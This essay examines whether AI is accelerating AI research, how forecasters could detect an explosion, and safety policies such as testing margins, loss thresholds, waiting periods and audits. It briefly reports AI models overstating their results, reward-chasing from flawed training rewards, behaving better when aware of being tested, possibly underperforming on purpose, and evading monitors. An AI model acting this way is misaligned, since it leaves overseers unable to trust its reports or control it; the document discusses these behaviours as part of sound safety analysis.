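Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development Claude leads from start to finish, under human supervision. The share rose from almost zero early in 2026 to 26% by August. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and the rest took people as long as before, they could complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work in the same time. A 1.7-fold speed-up must therefore come largely from Claude's help with the work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

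Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation is risky because a company naturally hands over the easiest work first. Claude's measured share also depends on how the company divides its research into tasks, so ten routine analyses could count for more than the one decision that determines whether the next model succeeds.

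Tests of independent research have gone much worse. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test that asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

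In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. An AI that can't find a good research direction can still save a lot of time for a researcher who can, by writing the code and running the experiments. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to model training. The failures are therefore better evidence against self-improvement without people than against a twofold speed-up. They are also few, since Epoch tested one invention and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions.

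In Epoch's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results, and a researcher who relied on such reports could easily overestimate how much AI was speeding up the work. Code that passes tests can also be less useful than it seems. METR's *Notes* summarizes an earlier study which found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

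### Steady growth or an explosion?

A company that is improving twice as fast as before may stay at that pace or speed up much further. METR saw no sign of a major limit on algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its current view. The absence of a known bottleneck also doesn't establish that there will be an acceleration, because progress could continue at a constant speed.

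Suppose that a capability index has started rising by 28 points a year. In the steady case, it keeps rising at that rate. In the explosive case, better AI keeps speeding up the research, and after t years the rate is

28/(1 − t/2)

The rate is 28 at the start, 56 after one year and 112 after a year and a half. The total gain after t years is −56 × ln(1 − t/2), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Months | Gain if growth is steady | Gain if growth is explosive |
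|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 9 | 21 | 26 |
| 12 | 28 | 39 |
| 18 | 42 | 78 |
| 24 | 56 | no limit |

No real index would reach infinity, but under the formula the two cases look similar at first. After six months they differ by only 2 points, which is within the error of a real index. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its public index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4.

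After a year the gap is 11 points, which would look easy to detect if the forecaster knew that the starting rate was exactly 28 points a year. But METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times an old rate of about 15 points a year allows starting rates from about 22 to 42. A gain of 39 points in a year could therefore come from explosive growth or from steady growth that was faster than the best estimate.

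Explosive growth could be hard to distinguish from a straight line early on. A line with a freely chosen starting point and slope can stay within 2 points of the explosive curve for the first 12 months. After 15 months the largest miss is about 3 points, and after 18 months it is between 6 and 7. With scores as uncertain as today's, a forecaster might not be sure that growth was explosive until three quarters of the time had passed.

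More models would narrow the uncertainty, but by less than if their errors were independent. If the benchmarks are too easy for the best models, all of those models' scores are distorted in the same way, and averaging won't remove the error. People outside the company would also learn the scores late. If the company keeps its models internal for three months, outsiders see the month 12 scores only in month 15.

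Small changes in the formula have large effects on the forecast. If the rate is 28/(1 − t/4), the total gain after six months is 15 points, halfway between the 14 and 16 of the other two cases. But the curve becomes infinite after four years instead of two. Discussing the reactions to METR's assessment in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi likewise says that past observations are noisy and that slight differences in acceleration lead to very different dates.

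An apparent acceleration can also end by itself. A single large model can lift the trend for a few months, as Ord suspects Mythos Preview did. A change in which company leads can have a similar effect. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined revenue grew faster, even without either company speeding up.

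For instance, if one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-, 6.6- and 8.2-fold in the next three. Someone who saw only the total might predict an explosion, but at these rates the total can never grow more than tenfold a year. An index that follows the best model from any company could mislead in the same way if the lead passed to a company whose models had been improving faster all along.

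### Data that would tell them apart sooner

Besides using scores to measure the results of self-improvement, forecasters could measure the process itself. The most precise measure may be generation time, the length of one round of self-improvement, because a developer can date each round to within days. If the rounds get shorter, the process is speeding up in that respect.

The three unreleased models at Anthropic finished training within about four months. The company may have worked on them in parallel, and how much each contributed to the next isn't public, so the dates don't establish that a generation takes only a month or two. Shorter generations could also bring smaller improvements, so the dates are informative only together with the gain from each generation.

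Measuring how much of AI development is automated would show whether people are becoming the limit. Suppose AI does a share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The work then goes twice as fast when the share is 50%, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The last few percentage points matter far more than the first, so progress could speed up sharply even if automation rose at a steady rate. For the measure to serve as a warning, a company would have to weight tasks by the human time they still require, including time spent checking the AI's work. Compute could become the next limit, which would make the gains much smaller.

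It would also help to know whether improvements are getting harder to find faster than AI adds research effort. A company could record how much human work, AI work and experimental compute each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took. Anthropic has at least part of this data, since METR saw its figures on algorithmic efficiency, staff and spending on AI agents.

None of these records separates AI's contribution from everything else that changed in the same months. A company could measure that contribution by randomly assigning some research teams an older model for a few weeks, then comparing the teams' progress on similar problems. Research results are irregular, so the trial would need many teams, and a company competing with others would be reluctant to slow any of them down. But repeating the trial every few months would show whether AI's effect on research was growing, without relying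 on researchers' impressions of their own productivity.

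## What can safety decisions rest on if jumps cannot be forecast?

Safety decisions can rest on regular tests if the trigger for action is set low enough that a system is unlikely to pass the dangerous level before the next test. This still requires forecasting the largest gain to expect within a few months, but that is easier than predicting when a particular ability will appear. In late 2026, AI companies proposed adding shared limits and waiting periods.

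### How large the margin must be

Suppose a company decides that a system scoring 200 on a capability index would need much stronger safeguards. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and the company tests every three months, so the trend adds 3.5 points between tests. The company also wants to allow for one jump of 6 points above the trend, about the size of the jump with Claude Mythos Preview. On these assumptions, a score can rise by at most 9.5 points between tests, so the trigger has to be at 190.5. A system that scores 190, just below the trigger, would then score at most 199.5 at the next test.

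The margin has to be large enough for a quarter with a jump. If a 6-point jump comes once every eight quarters and the average gain is 4.25 points a quarter, a margin of 4.25 points would be large enough in seven quarters and too small in the one with the jump.

| Time between tests | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 months | 9.5 | 13 |
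| 6 months | 13 | 20 |

Testing more often shrinks only the part of the margin that comes from the trend. Even daily tests would leave a margin of 6 points, because a jump can happen all at once when a new model finishes training. The drawback of a 9.5-point margin is that the company would usually have to act about eight months before the trend reached the dangerous level, given progress of 14 points a year.

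A real margin would have to be even larger. If a measured score can be 2.5 points too low, the margin grows to 12 points. If the company also needs two months to strengthen its safeguards and keeps developing in the meantime, the margin grows to more than 14 points. The elicitation gap adds an amount that nobody can state precisely.

The hardest part is knowing which score is dangerous. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's loss chart. If a dangerous ability appears at a score of 185 instead of 200, a trigger set at 190.5 comes too late. Companies therefore also need to test for dangerous abilities directly, although scores on these tests may stay near zero until shortly before an ability appears.

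### How company policies have changed

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that apply this logic. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without safeguards and explain how test results will affect decisions about developing or releasing a model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, notes that such if-then commitments are compatible with many views about how fast AI will advance, because a company has to act only if a system reaches a capability threshold. But the commitments depend on accurate tests.

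Anthropic set numerical testing intervals and safety buffers, then abandoned some of them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes an early approach with tests every three months and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was too immature for it to predict the right size.

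The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy still used a margin but did not specify its size.

Intervals measured in effective compute have an advantage over intervals measured in months, because they get shorter when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if progress doubles in speed, so a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months at the normal rate and 3.8 at the faster one. A fixed number of months covers larger gains when progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, so a three-month interval began to cover a change in loss about seven times as large.

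Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy gives two ways for AI to cross the threshold for automated AI research:

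- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three model generations without it. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

The second condition leaves almost no margin, because progress may already have doubled in speed by the time anyone can measure it. Even then the measurement may be unclear, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in October ranged from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. In July it also specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI was making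 that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match.

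### Compute, loss or capability?

Training compute is the easiest measure for a limit to use because it is the easiest to know in advance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better algorithms had made the threshold a poor guide to capability. Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

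Pachocki's November essay for OpenAI proposes shared limits tied to pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

A limit based on loss addresses the problem of abilities that nobody has thought to test, because a falling loss warns that something new may appear even if no benchmark covers it. Companies can also forecast loss, an advantage Pachocki doesn't stress, so they could know before training that a planned model would cross the limit, whereas a capability index can be measured only after the model exists. The limit would also apply however much of the research AI had done, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce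 a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

There may be little time to agree on a loss threshold. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the rate of improvement since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, about two and a half months after that model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they consider loss, alongside other tests, the most promising basis for thresholds, and think the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitoring. They did not propose a figure for it.

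Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but objects to using it as the main limit, because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. Kaplan wants to add three kinds of measurement:

- a capability index, which includes the gains from post-training
- direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them
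- measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much people are still involved

The last of these could help reveal an explosion while an index still looks like a straight line. Kaplan also supports resident evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models.

He also worries that if only pretraining were capped, companies would take smaller pretrained models and train them harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. On automated tests of misalignment, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other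 two in between.

This is weak support for his argument. None of the four was a small model given extra reinforcement learning to make up for its size, which is the case he is worried about. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. Models with lower loss carry a risk too, because OpenAI found that they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will also improve.

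### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A waiting period between training a model and using it to improve its successor gives testers time to find out what the model can do, so nobody has to forecast it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for a US law. The others cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. He opposes stopping AI development altogether.

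Anthropic has begun by voluntarily waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier-advancing model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. These details come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer.

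Fourteen days is enough for automated benchmarks but short for anything more thorough. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within the longer wait. The voluntary wait also fits poorly with Anthropic's own policy, which gives the company 30 days to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model. The model could therefore be helping to build its successor before outsiders learn about the risk.

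The wait would slow research only slightly at first, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. With a 14-day wait, the company would lose about 3 days of research at the old pace, and with a 90-day wait it would lose 18. The slowdown grows if each model speeds up research by more, or if generations get shorter. A 90-day wait would also make each generation last at least 90 days, which would rule out a singularity but not very fast growth.

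Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay. He also said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

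A related proposal would limit the computing power used for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies shift computing from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations from California's governor that would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to AI-run AI research. The legislature has not yet acted on them. Such caps do not require predicting individual abilities, but how much they would slow AI progress depends on how much research relies on experiments, which is disputed.

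### Would companies game the measure?

A measure can stop being informative once people have a reason to manipulate it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Pretraining loss is especially easy to worsen deliberately. 机器之心 lists several methods from Kaplan's article, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. These methods need not weaken the finished product, so a company could keep its measured loss above a limit at almost no commercial cost.

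Kaplan argues that a capability index is safer, because a company that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This is convincing for a released model, which customers can test. It is less convincing for an internal model, because a company could test it with a poor setup and report a low score without losing customers. The model might also underperform on purpose.

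Written risk assessments have a similar weakness. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game, and asks who would judge whether the reports were good enough. Using several measures would help, since a company would have to distort them all consistently, but outsiders would still need access to the original data.

### Can outsiders check a delay?

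Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. Outsiders can't observe the 14-day wait either, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing is some evidence that the delay was real, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the filing doesn't let outsiders confirm how long the delay lasted or what the company did during it.

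Computing records could be a better check. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log how they use their chips and an independent auditor would verify the totals. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, and that auditors could use the same records to verify that a company waited before using a new model in capabilities research. Resident evaluators could look at the work itself. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host them, though thezvi reports that the evaluators are getting less access than employees because the companies want to protect their secrets.

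Access to internal models matters because the best ones can be well ahead of the public ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. At 14 points a year, that is about six months of progress. An outsider in the worked example who could test only released models would need a margin of 16.4 points instead of 9.5 to allow for such a lead. Rules that apply only at release would also not cover the period when an internal model may already be working on its successor.

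### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Critics also see the proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, can easily afford government tests, evaluators and a long wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. The post also cites a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in October. The bill would have let the government seek a court order against a model only if it posed an imminent and very large danger, and would have overridden some state rules.

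Amodei's later essay is less favorable to the company than that draft. thezvi quotes him as saying that federal law should primarily be a floor that lets states go further, and that following it should not protect companies from liability. A required wait could also mainly affect the leaders if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, since a company catching up would not have to wait. But much of the cost of audits and evaluators is the same for a small company as for a large one. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage this gives large companies by having the government pay for the tests or by charging companies according to their size.
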